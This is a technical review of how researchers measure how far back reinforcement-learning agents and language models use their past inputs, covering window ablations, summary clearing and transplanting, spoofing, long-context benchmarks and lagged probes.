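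Suppose an agent answers 100 yes-or-no questions per episode and gets one point for each correct answer. Sixty questions are about the present observation, 32 about the one 3 steps back, 6 about the one 10 steps back and 2 about the one 50 steps back. With its full history, the agent answers every question correctly. When its window leaves out the observation it needs, it guesses and is right half the time.

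| Window | Average return | Loss of return | Largest change in the probability of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 96 | 4% | 0.5 |
| 11 | 99 | 1% | 0.5 |
| 51 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

With a tolerance of 5%, the agent needs a window of 4, so the horizon is 3 steps. With a tolerance of 2%, it needs a window of 11, so the horizon is 10 steps. Both tolerances are reasonable, but both horizons are too short for the two questions that require 50 steps of memory.

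Published horizons also depend on such thresholds. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) defines a model's recall length as the longest context from which it can retrieve a hidden number with over 95% accuracy. A stricter threshold would either shorten that length or leave it unchanged.

A smaller tolerance also requires more data. If episode returns have a standard deviation of 10 points, a one-point loss is twice its standard error only with about 800 independent episodes in each condition. Testing both conditions on the same episodes usually reduces that number.

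**Average or worst case.** The last column of the table gives a horizon of 50 steps for any tolerance below 0.5 because it uses the largest change in any single answer. This worst-case criterion is better when one rare decision matters a great deal, but the experimenter has to find that decision first. A compromise is to average only over the moments when memory should matter, such as arrivals at the T-maze junction, as Dann and colleagues allow in their bound.

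Replacing a single old observation shows whether the agent depends on it when the rest of the history is intact, while truncation removes everything older than a cutoff and shows whether the agent can do without it. For the agent that outputs the XOR of the last two past bits, replacing either bit at random changes the output half the time, so replacing one lag at a time identifies both inputs. Memory Lens assigned all the information to the older bit.

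### The Recurrent Summary Memory study

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues used several of these ablations on Recurrent Summary Memory (RSM), their hybrid of a transformer and a recurrent network. RSM suits these experiments because old information can reach a decision by only one route inside the network.

RSM's working buffer holds the current block of up to 32 records, which the agent reads alongside its four-vector summary. When a new record arrives and the buffer is full, the network uses four learned queries to read the old summary and the buffer, turns the results into a new summary that replaces the old one, and clears the buffer. The agent can therefore retain information from earlier blocks only if it enters the summary and survives every later rewrite. Wang and colleagues trained the summary only through the agent's ordinary reward-based learning, with no separate objective for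 remembering.

They trained each agent three times, for 8 million steps each time, and tested it on 256 new tasks of each of four kinds:

- In Key-to-Door, the agent repeatedly searches a dark 8 × 8 room for a hidden key and door, which stay in the same places across attempts.
- In CountRecall, the agent sees 104 cards in turn and must say how many of a given category have appeared.
- In MazeRunner, the agent must reach three goals in a maze with hidden walls and scrambled controls.
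- In the passive T-maze, the corridor is 128 cells long.

The control is a version of the RSM trained with its summary reset at every block, so it never learned to rely on the summary. The full RSM opened 29.1 doors in 500 steps and had a CountRecall accuracy of 0.989, while the control opened 2.0 doors and had an accuracy of 0.680.

In MazeRunner, RSM reached 80.4% of the goals and the control reached 73.8%. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 3.3 to 10.5 percentage points, and RSM was ahead in all three training runs. Wang and colleagues reported no consistent difference because they had set a practical margin of 10 points. A margin of 5 points would have reversed that verdict. They call two agents equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin. This is a good rule for window ablations too, because failing to detect a drop may only mean that the experiment was too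 small.

**Clearing.** Wang and colleagues then took the trained RSM agents and reset the summary at every block boundary, leaving the buffer intact. The benefit of the summary disappeared on all four tasks and in every training run. In the T-maze, performance fell to that of an agent that always turns the same way. In CountRecall and the 4,000-step version of MazeRunner, the agents with reset summaries did worse than the control, which means they could not use the strategy that the control had learned from the buffer alone.

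**Transplanting.** At one block boundary, the researchers replaced the summary with one that the same trained network had written in a different task. In Key-to-Door, the agent visited the location of the other task's key on its next attempt far more often than with its own summary or a cleared one. It also opened fewer doors for the rest of the task than after a single clearing. In CountRecall, the agent answered with the other task's counts until the next rewrite, and then its answers moved partly towards the correct ones. The visits to the other key's location are stronger evidence than the effect of clearing, because a merely confused agent would have no reason to go there.

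**Blocking.** The researchers also left the summary in place but made it harder to read, by subtracting a number β from its attention scores whenever the agent chose an action. This multiplies the summary's weight, before normalisation, by exp(−β), and an infinite β makes the summary unreadable. The network wrote new summaries as usual. Performance fell as β grew, and full blocking reduced it to the control's level in Key-to-Door and below that level in CountRecall. Blocking the earlier records in the buffer lowered performance about as much, so the agent needed both the summary and the earlier records.

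The agent's attention to the summary would have been a poor indicator of this dependence. The agent attended to the summary barely more on questions whose evidence remained only there than on other questions.

### RSM beyond its training length

In the 4,000-step runs, which were eight times as long as the longest training task, the agents either stayed in the same room or maze or moved to a new one at intervals. Wang and colleagues never reset the agents' memories. They compared RSM with the GRU, the full-history transformer and Memo, a transformer that adds four new summary vectors for every block and keeps them all. The table gives the number of doors opened or goals reached. The first three columns cover 500 steps each. The Key-to-Door figure for new rooms is an average per room, and the last column is a rate per 500 steps in the fourth maze.

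| Agent | Key-to-Door, first 500 steps | Key-to-Door, last 500 | MazeRunner, last 500 | Key-to-Door, new rooms | MazeRunner, fourth maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSM | 29.1 | 46.0 | 26.6 | 9.4 | 23.0 |
| Control without carried summary | 2.0 | 2.9 | 19.2 | 1.9 | 17.9 |
| GRU | 29.6 | 40.6 | 19.1 | 1.6 | 16.1 |
| Full-history transformer | 27.4 | 28.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Memo | 29.6 | 10.6 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

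Four of the agents perform about equally in the first 500 steps of Key-to-Door and very differently later. RSM succeeds over 4,000 steps, but it returns to the key and the door on each attempt, so it receives the same information repeatedly. Its success therefore does not show that it can use information from 4,000 steps earlier. In the T-maze, the cue appears only once, and Wang and colleagues report results for a corridor of 128 cells. In CountRecall, RSM was about as accurate as the full-history transformer on evidence that had been through up to three rewrites.

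Wiping the memory between attempts on one maze showed that the past can help one agent and harm another. In the last 500 steps, wiping reduced RSM's goals from 26.6 to 22.2 but raised Memo's from 1.8 to 22.2. It also raised the goals of an RSM variant from 5.0 to 21.2. This variant adds each new summary to the old one instead of replacing it, and its summaries had grown tens of times larger than RSM's. Wang and colleagues prove that replacement keeps every summary vector below a fixed size, but for addition they can prove only a limit that rises with each rewrite.

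Old information also sometimes hindered RSM. When the room changed, RSM opened a door in 34% of the new rooms, while the control did so in 72%. RSM still opened more doors overall because it could return repeatedly to a door it had found, which the control could not do. RSM may have kept searching where the old key had been, but the experiment doesn't show what misled it.

### When the altered past confuses the agent

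A drop in performance after an ablation may mean that the agent lost information it needed, or that the altered input misled it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these effects deletion and spoofing. In Bakker's T-maze, a perfect agent that loses its cue and guesses drops from 4 points to 1.95 because of deletion. If the experimenter reverses every cue instead, the agent always turns the wrong way and scores −0.1, and the further drop from 1.95 is due to spoofing.

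Li and Janson reduce spoofing by searching for the constant replacement that gives the lowest average loss. A random replacement chosen independently of the input can't do better, because its average loss is a weighted average of the losses from constant replacements.

They tested the method on internal components of GPT-2-small, a language model, in a task of completing sentences with the right name. For the median component, the best constant caused only 11.1% as much damage as zeroing it and 17.7% as much as using its value from another input. Spoofing therefore accounted for most of a typical component's apparent importance under those two methods. The same search would work for old observations, though the percentages may be different.

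Replacing past observations with ones from another episode keeps each observation similar to those the agent has seen before, but the resulting history may make no sense. For example, a robot's history might show one room until ten steps ago and another since then.

Training a separate agent for each window length avoids unfamiliar inputs. It shows what an agent can achieve with m observations, which may differ from what the original agent uses. In CountRecall, RSM's control shows that an agent can reach an accuracy of 0.680 without the summary. The trained RSM agent did worse than that when its summary was cleared, so the full drop in accuracy is a poor estimate of how much the summary's information is worth, though it is a fair measure of how much that particular agent depends on the summary.

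Retrained agents may differ in other ways too. Wang, He and colleagues compare the returns of agents with and without memory on their fully visible games. They call the difference Memory Bias, which reflects side effects such as extra parameters or harder training. Wang and colleagues limited this problem by giving the control the same network components as RSM.

Sometimes the full history is the unfamiliar input. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested a version of Mamba-2 with 1.3 billion parameters on texts of 8,192 tokens, four times its training length. Removing the earliest tokens changed its predictions substantially. The model's predictions also became worse beyond its training length, so this large effect may not indicate a good long memory. The researchers attribute the problem to long texts driving the network into states that did not occur in training. In a smaller Mamba-2, the spread of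 the state's values almost doubled between 2,048 and 8,192 tokens.

They then used transplants as a training method, training models for a further 500 steps with each text starting from the final state of an unrelated one. This let models trained on sequences of about 2,000 tokens handle sequences of 128,000, and it removed the excessive dependence on the earliest tokens. When an ablation has a large effect, it is therefore worth checking whether the truncated run performs better, which would mean the old inputs were hurting performance.

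### When the past contains several copies

Suppose an agent has seen the same sign on each of the last three steps, can't see it now, and follows the majority of the three copies. Reversing any one copy doesn't change the agent's action, so an experimenter who tests one lag at a time will find no memory, even though the action depends entirely on the past.

Reversing two or three copies together reveals the dependence. Truncation also reveals it, but gives a horizon of only one step if the latest copy is enough by itself. That horizon correctly measures how much history the agent needs. Testing whether the agent can also use the older copies requires removing the newest one and keeping the others.

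Testing every combination of 20 past inputs would take about a million ablations, so researchers have to guess which inputs carry the same information and remove those together. The same applies to an agent with several internal stores. Blocking either RSM's buffer or its summary alone substantially reduced performance, so neither store could replace the other. If neither block had reduced performance, the researchers would have needed to block both at once before concluding that the agent used no memory.

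### When the ablated agent ends up somewhere else

If an ablated agent takes one different action, it may reach a situation it would otherwise have avoided, and its later actions then differ for that reason too. If an ablation changes the action in only 1% of steps, fewer than one run in a hundred will go 500 steps without a changed action. The final return therefore reflects both the loss of memory and the agent's ability to recover from mistakes. Recovery can hide a loss of memory in Key-to-Door, where an agent that forgets where the key is can search for it again, but not in the T-maze, where the agent cannot see the cue again.

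To isolate the direct effect, the experimenter can record normal episodes and compute the agent's action probabilities twice at each step, once with the full history and once with the ablated one. The episode always continues with the recorded action, so both calculations follow the same trajectory. This measures how much each decision depends on the past, but not how small changes add up over an episode. The experimenter can measure that cumulative effect by letting the ablated agent choose its own actions throughout the episode.

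In a recorded episode, the agent chose its actions with its full memory, so those actions may reveal what it remembered. To remove the first symbol completely in Repeat First, for example, the experimenter must also replace the recorded answers that repeat it.

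## How far back transformers use their context

A language model's predictions are easy to compare along a fixed record. The experimenter takes an existing text and has the model predict each token twice, once from everything before it and once from a shortened or altered version. The usual score is the loss, the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so raising the loss by 0.01 nats raises perplexity by about 1%. As in a recorded episode, recent text may repeat old information, so a model that loses the original can still use the repetition.

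### LSTM language models in 2018

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) measured how much earlier text LSTM language models use in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*. They gave trained LSTMs only the last n tokens before each target word, with n between 5 and 1,000, and defined the effective context size as the n at which perplexity comes within 1–2% of its value with the full text. Perplexity was about 1% above that value with 150 tokens on newspaper articles and 250 on Wikipedia articles, so they put the effective context at about 200 tokens on average. Changing the size of the network, or how many steps errors were backpropagated in training, changed the perplexity but not how it depended on n.

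The figure of 200 tokens is an average over words that depend on very different amounts of context. The LSTM predicted frequent words just as well from only the last 50 tokens, but it needed more than 200 for infrequent words. For determiners such as "the", the last 10 tokens were enough.

Khandelwal and colleagues also altered the distant text without shortening it. With a context of 300 tokens, shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back had no effect on the loss, but replacing it with a random stretch of training text did. So the LSTM used which words appeared far back, but not their order. It also made little use of distant text for copying. When a word's only earlier occurrences were more than 50 tokens back, deleting them raised the loss less than deleting all the distant text, which suggests that the LSTM used distant text mainly as a clue to the topic.

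### Information that a trained model can use

Khandelwal and colleagues altered the text only at test time. They point out that a model trained on altered text would probably have done better, so their measured losses are upper bounds. In *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, O'Connor and Andreas (2021) removed this mismatch between training and test text by training a new transformer for each alteration.

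Their aim was to measure usable information, meaning the information that a model of a given kind can actually extract. If a text contains a scrambled ("hashed") version of a password, the mutual information between the text and the password is high, because very few passwords produce that hash. The usable information is close to zero, because no known efficient method can recover the password. O'Connor and Andreas define the ablated information as the share of usable information that an alteration removes:

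A = (L_altered − L_full) / (L_recent − L_full)

L_full is the loss with the whole context, L_recent is the loss with only the recent tokens, and L_altered is the loss with the recent tokens intact and everything older altered. Each loss comes from models trained and tested under the same condition. If L_full is 3.00, L_recent is 3.04 and L_altered is 3.01, then A is 0.01/0.04, which means the alteration removed a quarter of what the older text had contributed.

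The models used the architecture of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and were trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia. Each alteration applied to 512 older tokens, which were followed by up to 512 intact tokens. The "mid-range" column below covers predictions within the first 256 intact tokens, and the "long-range" column covers the next 256.

| Change to the older text | Removed, mid-range | Removed, long-range |
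|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle groups of three words | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle the words inside each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle groups of three within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
| Shuffle whole sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Substitute the preceding 512 tokens of the same document | 55% | 69% |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |

Unlike the LSTM, these transformers could use word order from hundreds of tokens back, since shuffling all the words removed most of the long-range benefit. The order of whole sentences mattered much less. Replacing the context with earlier text on the same subject removed more than half of the benefit in both ranges, so the transformers were using more than the topic of the distant text.

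The paper's abstract gives a loss of less than 15% of the usable information both for shuffling words within sentences and for keeping only the nouns, but some of the measured losses are larger. Keeping only nouns removed 20% in the mid-range, and shuffling all the words within each sentence removed 55% in the long range. These percentages are also shares of a small total. Lengthening the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by roughly 4%, which is a gain of about 0.04 nats per token, and 14% of that is about 0.006 nats.

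One alteration improved prediction in the long range. Models that saw only the content words of the older text (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) did better than models that saw all of it. Deleting words can't add information, and O'Connor and Andreas suspect that the deletion reduced overfitting.

Deleting classes of words only at test time seriously hurt performance. The same deletion can therefore harm a model that wasn't trained with it but be harmless to one that was. Measuring the memory horizon of an existing model requires altering the text only at test time, as with window ablations of agents.

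### Transformers with 8,000-token windows

By 2021, some transformers could read 8,192 tokens at once. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested one of them, the Routing Transformer, on books published before 1919. Most of its layers attend only to nearby tokens, but the top two can also attend to distant tokens whose content resembles the present query. The comparison model had the same weights but only local attention.

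Sun and colleagues chose 220,000 target tokens near the ends of long inputs and varied how much text came before them. The Routing Transformer's perplexity stopped falling at about 2,000 tokens, and the local model's began to level off at about 1,000. The gap between the two barely changed with context length, so most of the Routing Transformer's advantage came from better handling of nearby text. Shuffling or replacing up to 6,000 of the oldest tokens had little effect on the Routing Transformer's overall perplexity.

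Some tokens and some types of book did benefit from more distant text. Words that had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier became steadily easier to predict as the context grew to the full 8,000 tokens. Predictions of the later pieces of split words, such as "cade" and "ro" in "Trocadero", improved until about 5,000 tokens. For infrequent tokens, perplexity fell from about 1,200 to 1,180 as the context grew from 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, then rose back to 1,200. In fiction and other continuous narratives, perplexity kept falling until about 5,000 tokens.

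In the most striking case, a model predicting the "V" of "Chapter V" in a novel relied on the previous chapter heading, 2,300 tokens back. When Sun and colleagues changed that heading from "Chapter IV" to "Chapter V", the loss on the "V" rose by more than 10, which in nats means its probability fell by a factor of more than 20,000. The average loss over all tokens did not reveal this dependence.

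### How an average hides a decisive memory

Suppose that a longer context helps with only one token in every 1,000, but raises that token's log-probability by 5 nats. Its probability might go from 0.6% to 89%, which is the difference between almost never producing the right token and nearly always doing so. The mean loss falls by

5/1,000 = 0.005 nats

and perplexity falls by 0.5%. Under Khandelwal and colleagues' criterion, a context that leaves out this information is already long enough, because the remaining difference is below 1%. If the token is the code to a door or the name of a file to delete, everything the agent does next may depend on it.

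Small losses on other tokens can hide the gain almost entirely. If the extra text also makes the other 999 tokens harder by 0.005 nats each, the total gain is 5 nats and the total loss is 4.995, so the curve of loss against context length is practically flat. In Sun and colleagues' study, predictions of infrequent tokens got worse again beyond 5,000 tokens of context, which shows that extra context can do this kind of harm.

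More data would not solve the problem, because the average would still be 0.005. But a sample of 220,000 tokens would contain about 220 affected tokens, which are easy to find if the experimenter records the change in loss for every token. They would show up in the share of tokens whose loss changes by more than, say, 1 nat, or in a separate average for tokens that should need old information, such as names that last appeared far back.

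As with agents, the horizon depends on whether the measure is an average or a worst case. The Routing Transformer's horizon was about 2,000 tokens when measured by average loss and at least 2,300 when measured by the chapter heading. For models with much longer windows, the two measures could differ far more.

### Advertised and measured context in 2026

Some context windows are now more than a hundred times longer than the Routing Transformer's. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, list 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5, 256,000 for Kimi K2.6, 1 million for Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.2, and 1.05 million for GPT-5.6 Sol. They estimate that *War and Peace* is about 753,000 tokens long. *GPT-6 Astra*, a page by the vendor Opper, lists 1.1 million tokens for that model.

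A model's accuracy near the limit of a short context window is weak evidence of how well it would use a longer one. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey from March, gives an example from OpenAI's models. GPT-5.2 had a window of 256,000 tokens, so its accuracy could not be measured beyond that length. GPT-5.4 accepted a million tokens, and its accuracy declined beyond 256,000.

The survey's main test is MRCR v2, which OpenAI developed. It places several requests with the same format, along with their responses, in a very long conversation full of distracting material. The model must then reproduce one of the responses, such as the sixth. The eight-needle version has eight of these request-response pairs, so the model has to work out which matching passage comes sixth, not just find one of them.

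GraphWalks tests whether a model can follow connections in a long list of links between points. In the "parents" version, the model must name every point that links directly to a given one. In the BFS (breadth-first search) version, it must follow links outwards from a starting point. The table's MRCR scores come from OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and its GraphWalks scores come from Anthropic's June 2026 system card, as quoted by the blog Agentpedia.

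| Model | Test | Shorter input | Longer input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | MRCR v2, eight needles | 91.5% (256K–512K tokens) | 73.8% (512K–1M) |
| GPT-6 Astra | MRCR v2, eight needles | 100.0% (256K–512K) | 96.3% (512K–1M) |
| Opus 4.8 | GraphWalks BFS | 85.9 (256K) | 68.1 (1M) |
| Mythos 5 | GraphWalks BFS | 91.1 (256K) | 79.4 (1M) |

GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by almost 18 points well within its advertised context window, while GPT-6 Astra lost less than 4 points over the same range. Astra could not have scored 96.3% without using information from hundreds of thousands of tokens back, so its memory horizon on this test is close to its context length. OpenAI reports the best score across all levels of reasoning effort, so users who choose a lower level may see lower accuracy.

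The classic Needle in a Haystack test requires a model to retrieve a fact from one sentence hidden in unrelated text. Harder tests require several facts from the same text. Belcak and colleagues used two of these, Counting-Stars and BABILong. Counting-Stars scatters 32 numbers through a document, and one version includes wrong numbers that the text later corrects. BABILong hides short facts in the text of books, and its questions require chaining or counting them.

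Errors accumulate quickly in tests that require a model to find several facts. If a model finds each fact with a probability of 98% and the errors are independent, it finds all of 10 facts 82% of the time and all of 32 only 52% of the time. Its score can therefore drop as the number of facts grows, even if it can reach just as far back.

GraphWalks partly separates finding links in a long context from following them through several steps. With a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on the parents version and 79.4 on BFS. The model could evidently find the relevant links at that distance, so most of its trouble with BFS probably came from following them. A researcher who had only the BFS score might mistake this difficulty for a limit on memory.

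*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models retrieve facts near the start and end of a long prompt more reliably than facts in between. The paper tested Claude with questions that named a drug, its target and a type of laboratory test, which together matched exactly one answer. It found no such effect, even with prompts that filled 97.5% of Claude's context window.

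The precise questions may explain the difference, because they left few plausible alternatives. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) attributes the decline of retrieval in long contexts to competing material, not to length itself. The attention formula shows how this could happen. Suppose the relevant entry's score is 15 above that of each of a million unrelated entries. Its attention weight is

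1 / (1 + 1,000,000·e^(−15)) = 0.77

If there are only seven other entries, but each scores just 1 below the relevant one, its weight is

1 / (1 + 7·e^(−1)) = 0.28

In this example, seven tokens similar to the target draw more attention away from it than a million unrelated tokens do. The example covers only one attention step, and a real model has many, but it shows why a test with unrelated filler may overestimate how well a model will find one version of a document among several drafts.

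In position tests, lag can also vary with total length. A fact 10% of the way through a document is 90,000 tokens from the end if the document has 100,000 tokens, and 450,000 from the end if it has 500,000. To separate the two, the experimenter can keep the fact 45,000 tokens before the question and vary the amount of text before the fact. If accuracy falls, lag can't be the cause because it hasn't changed.

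Belcak and colleagues tested whether Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol need a long context for software engineering, research and question answering by regularly condensing it, typically to between 16,000 and 50,000 tokens. The models lost little or no accuracy. Performance on long software tasks did not collapse even when the models took at most one action before each condensation. Generating a token with 256,000 tokens of context cost 3.6 to 7 times as much as with 16,000, depending on the model.

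These results concern what the tasks require when a summary carries past information forward, and they don't measure how much of its history a model uses when it can access the full history.

**Loss on natural text.** Retrieval scores don't measure how much old context helps with ordinary prediction. The only long-context results in OpenAI's announcement are the two MRCR scores, and it includes no curve of loss against context length. The plateaus at 200 and 2,000 tokens were measured on models from 2018 and 2021, and GPT-6 Astra's retrieval scores are not a sound basis for extending those figures to it. A model that can find a sentence half a million tokens back may still predict most words from the last few paragraphs, because most words don't depend on anything older. Measuring this would require predicting the same target tokens with contexts from a thousand to a million tokens long,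 then recording the change in loss for each token as well as the mean.

### Transformer agents

The same problem takes a different form in agents, because they must often learn from reward alone what to look for in their context. Transformer agents can learn to use a cue from 1,500 steps earlier in a T-maze, but they can also fail to use records that are well within their context.

Pleines and colleagues compared a GRU with Transformer-XL, a transformer that stores its layers' past outputs and attends to them later. In one of their tasks, Mortar Mayhem, the agent sees ten commands, each telling it to move to a neighbouring tile or stay put, and must then carry them out in order. A mistake ends the episode. The transformer learned to complete all ten commands when it was also trained to reconstruct its observations, but only about one otherwise. The GRU completed about six.

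In the endless version, the agent sees one new command per round and must then carry out the whole list from the beginning. The GRU lasted more than 3,000 steps and the transformer little more than 400.

The obvious explanation is that the transformer ran out of context, but it didn't. It had three layers, each with a window of 256 steps, so information could reach it from up to

3 × (256 − 1) + 1 = 766 steps

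counting the present one. Its episodes usually ended long before that. Widening each layer's window to 512 steps, enough to cover a typical episode directly, did not close the gap. Size doesn't explain it either, because a GRU with slightly fewer parameters than the transformer still won by a large margin.

Changes to training helped more. The transformer originally completed 16 commands on average. Keeping the learning rate higher late in training raised the average to 25, and teaching the agent to predict which tile it should move to next raised it to up to 36. Combining these changes with information about the current time step brought it to 47 at best, still short of the GRU. The original agent had room for more commands than it used, and Pleines and colleagues had not found a training method that made full use of that room.

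The GRU's 3,000 steps, like RSM's 4,000-step runs, are not a memory horizon. The GRU agent repeats the whole list in every round, and Pleines and colleagues note that it could recover the old commands from its own recent movements.

Agents with little or no memory help show how much memory a task needs. In Mystery Path, the agent must stay on an invisible path. When Pleines and colleagues made the start and goal visible, an agent that saw only the last 16 frames learned to solve the task. With 4 frames the success rate was about 40%, and with no memory it was about 11%. In a version of Mortar Mayhem that displayed the whole list of commands throughout, an agent with no memory except a step counter completed 9.5 of the ten commands. It only needed to know its place in the list, which it could work out from the counter.

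The most direct evidence about a small transformer comes from an intervention in *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (Bloom and Bailey, 2023). The paper studies a decision transformer, which learns to predict the actions in recorded episodes instead of by trial and error. The recordings came from an agent that could solve the MiniGrid memory task. In this task, the agent sees a ball or a key at the start. It then walks forward four steps to a junction with a ball on one side and a key on the other, and must turn towards the object that matches the first one. On the best route, it sees the first object only once.

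The correct turn is an XOR of two facts, which object came first and which side has the ball, so the agent can't choose reliably without knowing which object came first. The model's context covers nine steps, and the task requires information from four steps back.

Bloom and Bailey looked for the old cue in the vectors the model uses to represent its observations, and found a direction that separated "ball first" from "key first". Changing the value along that direction reversed the model's choice, just as changing the object itself did. They also predicted which irrelevant objects, added to the scene, would push the value the same way, and these objects reversed the choice as effectively as a real change to the cue. The same objects also reversed the choice of a second model trained on the same recordings.

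The behaviour changed in a predictable direction, as it did with RSM's transplanted summaries. This is strong evidence that the model's choice depends on the old cue. The distracting objects also show how a seemingly neutral replacement can cause spoofing, because an object with no role in the task could turn the model's record of the cue into a false one.

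## Decoding past observations from the agent's state

Bloom and Bailey knew which old fact their agent needed, so they could look for it in the agent's internal vectors. Researchers can use probes to look for any past observation. A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to read a chosen quantity out of another network's internal state, while that network's weights stay fixed. If the probe can recover an old observation from the present state, the agent has stored something about it, though it may not use what it has stored.

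### Lagged probes

A lagged probe is a series of probes, one for each lag. For lag k, the researcher records many episodes, pairs each hidden state h_t with the observation from k steps earlier, and fits a linear map:

ô_(t-k) = W_k·h_t + b_k

The fit chooses the matrix W_k and the vector b_k that minimise the squared error. The score, measured on episodes that played no part in the fit, is

R²_k = 1 − (mean squared error of ô_(t-k)) / (variance of o_(t-k))

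A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average. A plot of R²_k against k shows how much the state retains from each lag. For independent inputs, the sum of the scores over all lags is the memory capacity. If the observations are categories, such as symbols or cards, the probe is a classifier and its accuracy replaces R².

The test data should come from different episodes than the training data, because neighbouring steps of one episode are so alike that a probe could score well by recognising the episode. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a study of a drone-flying LSTM agent, fits its probes on 250 simulated runs and tests them on 250 others.

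If an agent solves Copy-5 perfectly, keeps each symbol in its own part of the hidden state, and discards each symbol after repeating it, probe accuracy stays at 100% up to lag 5 and drops to chance at lag 6. Probes also detect memories that gradients don't detect. For example, multiplying the state of the one-unit latch by 2.09 recovers its cue of +2 or −2 even after 1,000 steps.

**Linear or nonlinear probes.** Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Conditional probing* that probes should measure usable information, the quantity that O'Connor and Andreas measured for distant text. How much information is usable depends on the type of function used to extract it, so choosing a type of probe means making a hypothesis about how the network encodes the information.

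A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of the state's numbers can recover a past observation. This is a natural choice because each layer of a network starts by taking weighted sums, so the agent's next layer could read the same information in one step. A nonlinear probe can find more, but a large one can also compute things that the network never did. For example, if a state holds only the agent's last two positions and its last action, a large probe could learn to infer whether the agent had hit a wall, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the agent detects collisions. It helps to try both types, because if only the nonlinear probe succeeds, the information is there but the agent would need further computation to use it.

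### The blind navigation agents

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) combines several kinds of probe with a window ablation. The agents were LSTMs with no camera or touch sensor, trained to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. At each step, an agent received only the goal's location, its own position and heading relative to where it started, and its previous action. It could move forward 25 cm, turn 10° left or right, or stop, and it had at most 2,000 steps.

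The blind agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes in new houses. Their path efficiency was 62.9%. This score is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the agent's route, with failures counted as zero. An earlier agent with a depth camera had about the same success rate (94.0%) but an efficiency of 83.0%. The blind agents spent most of their time following walls. A hand-written wall-following program reached an efficiency of only 46%, even when an oracle told it whether to turn left or right at each wall.

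The agent's present observation already includes its position and the goal, so what it needs to remember is mainly where the obstacles are.

Wijmans and colleagues limited the agent's memory by rebuilding the LSTM's state at every step from only the last k observations. With k = 1, the agents almost never reached the goal. Performance kept improving until k was about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travels 89 metres on average. Only this experiment in the study shows that the original agent's behaviour depends on old observations, but it doesn't show what the agent remembers.

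An agent trained with limited memory might need fewer than 1,000 steps of history, but probably needs more than 256. The 1,000-step figure may be too high because cutting the original agent's history makes the episode appear to begin at a different point, from which the agent might never have taken the recorded actions. When the researchers trained new agents with memory limited to k steps, these agents did better than the original agent with its history cut to k. But even with 256 steps, the largest limit the researchers had the resources to train, the new agents did not match unlimited memory.

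**Collisions.** The agents had no collision sensor, but they could infer a collision when they tried to move forward and their position barely changed. A linear probe on the LSTM's state detected whether the last action had caused a collision with 98% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing. Ten of the state's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96%. This experiment identifies something specific that the agent computes and where in the network it is. But the lag is only one step, so the result alone is not evidence of long memory.

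Transplanting a hidden state normally requires two runs of the same network. Wijmans and colleagues instead trained a second agent that began every trip with the first agent's final hidden state, so it could learn to interpret that state. The second agent had to travel from the same start to the same goal, and its path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with the first agent's 62.9%.

Only part of that 22-point gain came from the memory. The researchers also trained second agents that started with an empty memory, and others that started with the state of an untrained LSTM that they had led along the first agent's route. Second agents that inherited the trained agent's memory beat both groups by about 13 points, so a second agent with no inherited memory must have reached about 72%. Part of the remaining gain arose because the second agent attempted only trips on which the first had succeeded.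 Leaving out failures would raise the first agent's average to about 66%.

The 13 points are still strong evidence of stored spatial information. The memory helped just as much on the return trip from the goal to the start, so it was more than a list of moves to repeat. The second agent also cut out loops and crossed areas that the first agent had never visited. In effect, the second agent is a large nonlinear probe whose score is the quality of its route. A researcher can use this kind of probe to test whether a state is useful for navigation without first guessing what it contains. But because the second agent has its own weights, its success doesn't prove that the first agent used the same information.

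Wijmans and colleagues trained a decoder to take an agent's final hidden state and draw a floor plan of where the agent could walk. They scored each plan by dividing the area where the predicted and true free space overlapped by the total area they covered. The average was 32.5% for the trained agent and 12.5% for an untrained LSTM led along the same routes. Some of the detail came from regularities in house layouts that the decoder had learned. When an agent had followed one wall, the decoder often drew a parallel wall opposite, as in a corridor. But the decoder for the untrained LSTM could learn the same regularities, so they don't explain the difference between the two scores.

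The other experiments don't reveal how old the stored information is, so the researchers trained three-layer nonlinear decoders to recover, from the agent's state, its position k steps earlier, for k from 1 to 256. At 100 steps back, the average error was 1.0 metre. A decoder given a state from an unrelated trip had an error of 3.2 metres.

Errors were larger for positions on detours, the loops an agent made while looking for a way round an obstacle. In a sample of 216 episodes, 62% contained at least one detour, and the average detour lasted 101 steps. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets its detours, but the decoder may instead be relying on the agent's present position, which the hidden state reflects. From that position alone, it could predict that the agent was recently somewhere between the start and where it is now. This prediction would often be close on a direct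 route and wrong on a detour, even if the agent remembered neither. Using a state from an unrelated trip doesn't rule this out, because that removes information about the present position as well as the past.

The second agent's shortcuts also don't show whether the inherited memory included the detours. The agent was trained to arrive quickly, so it had reason to skip them either way.

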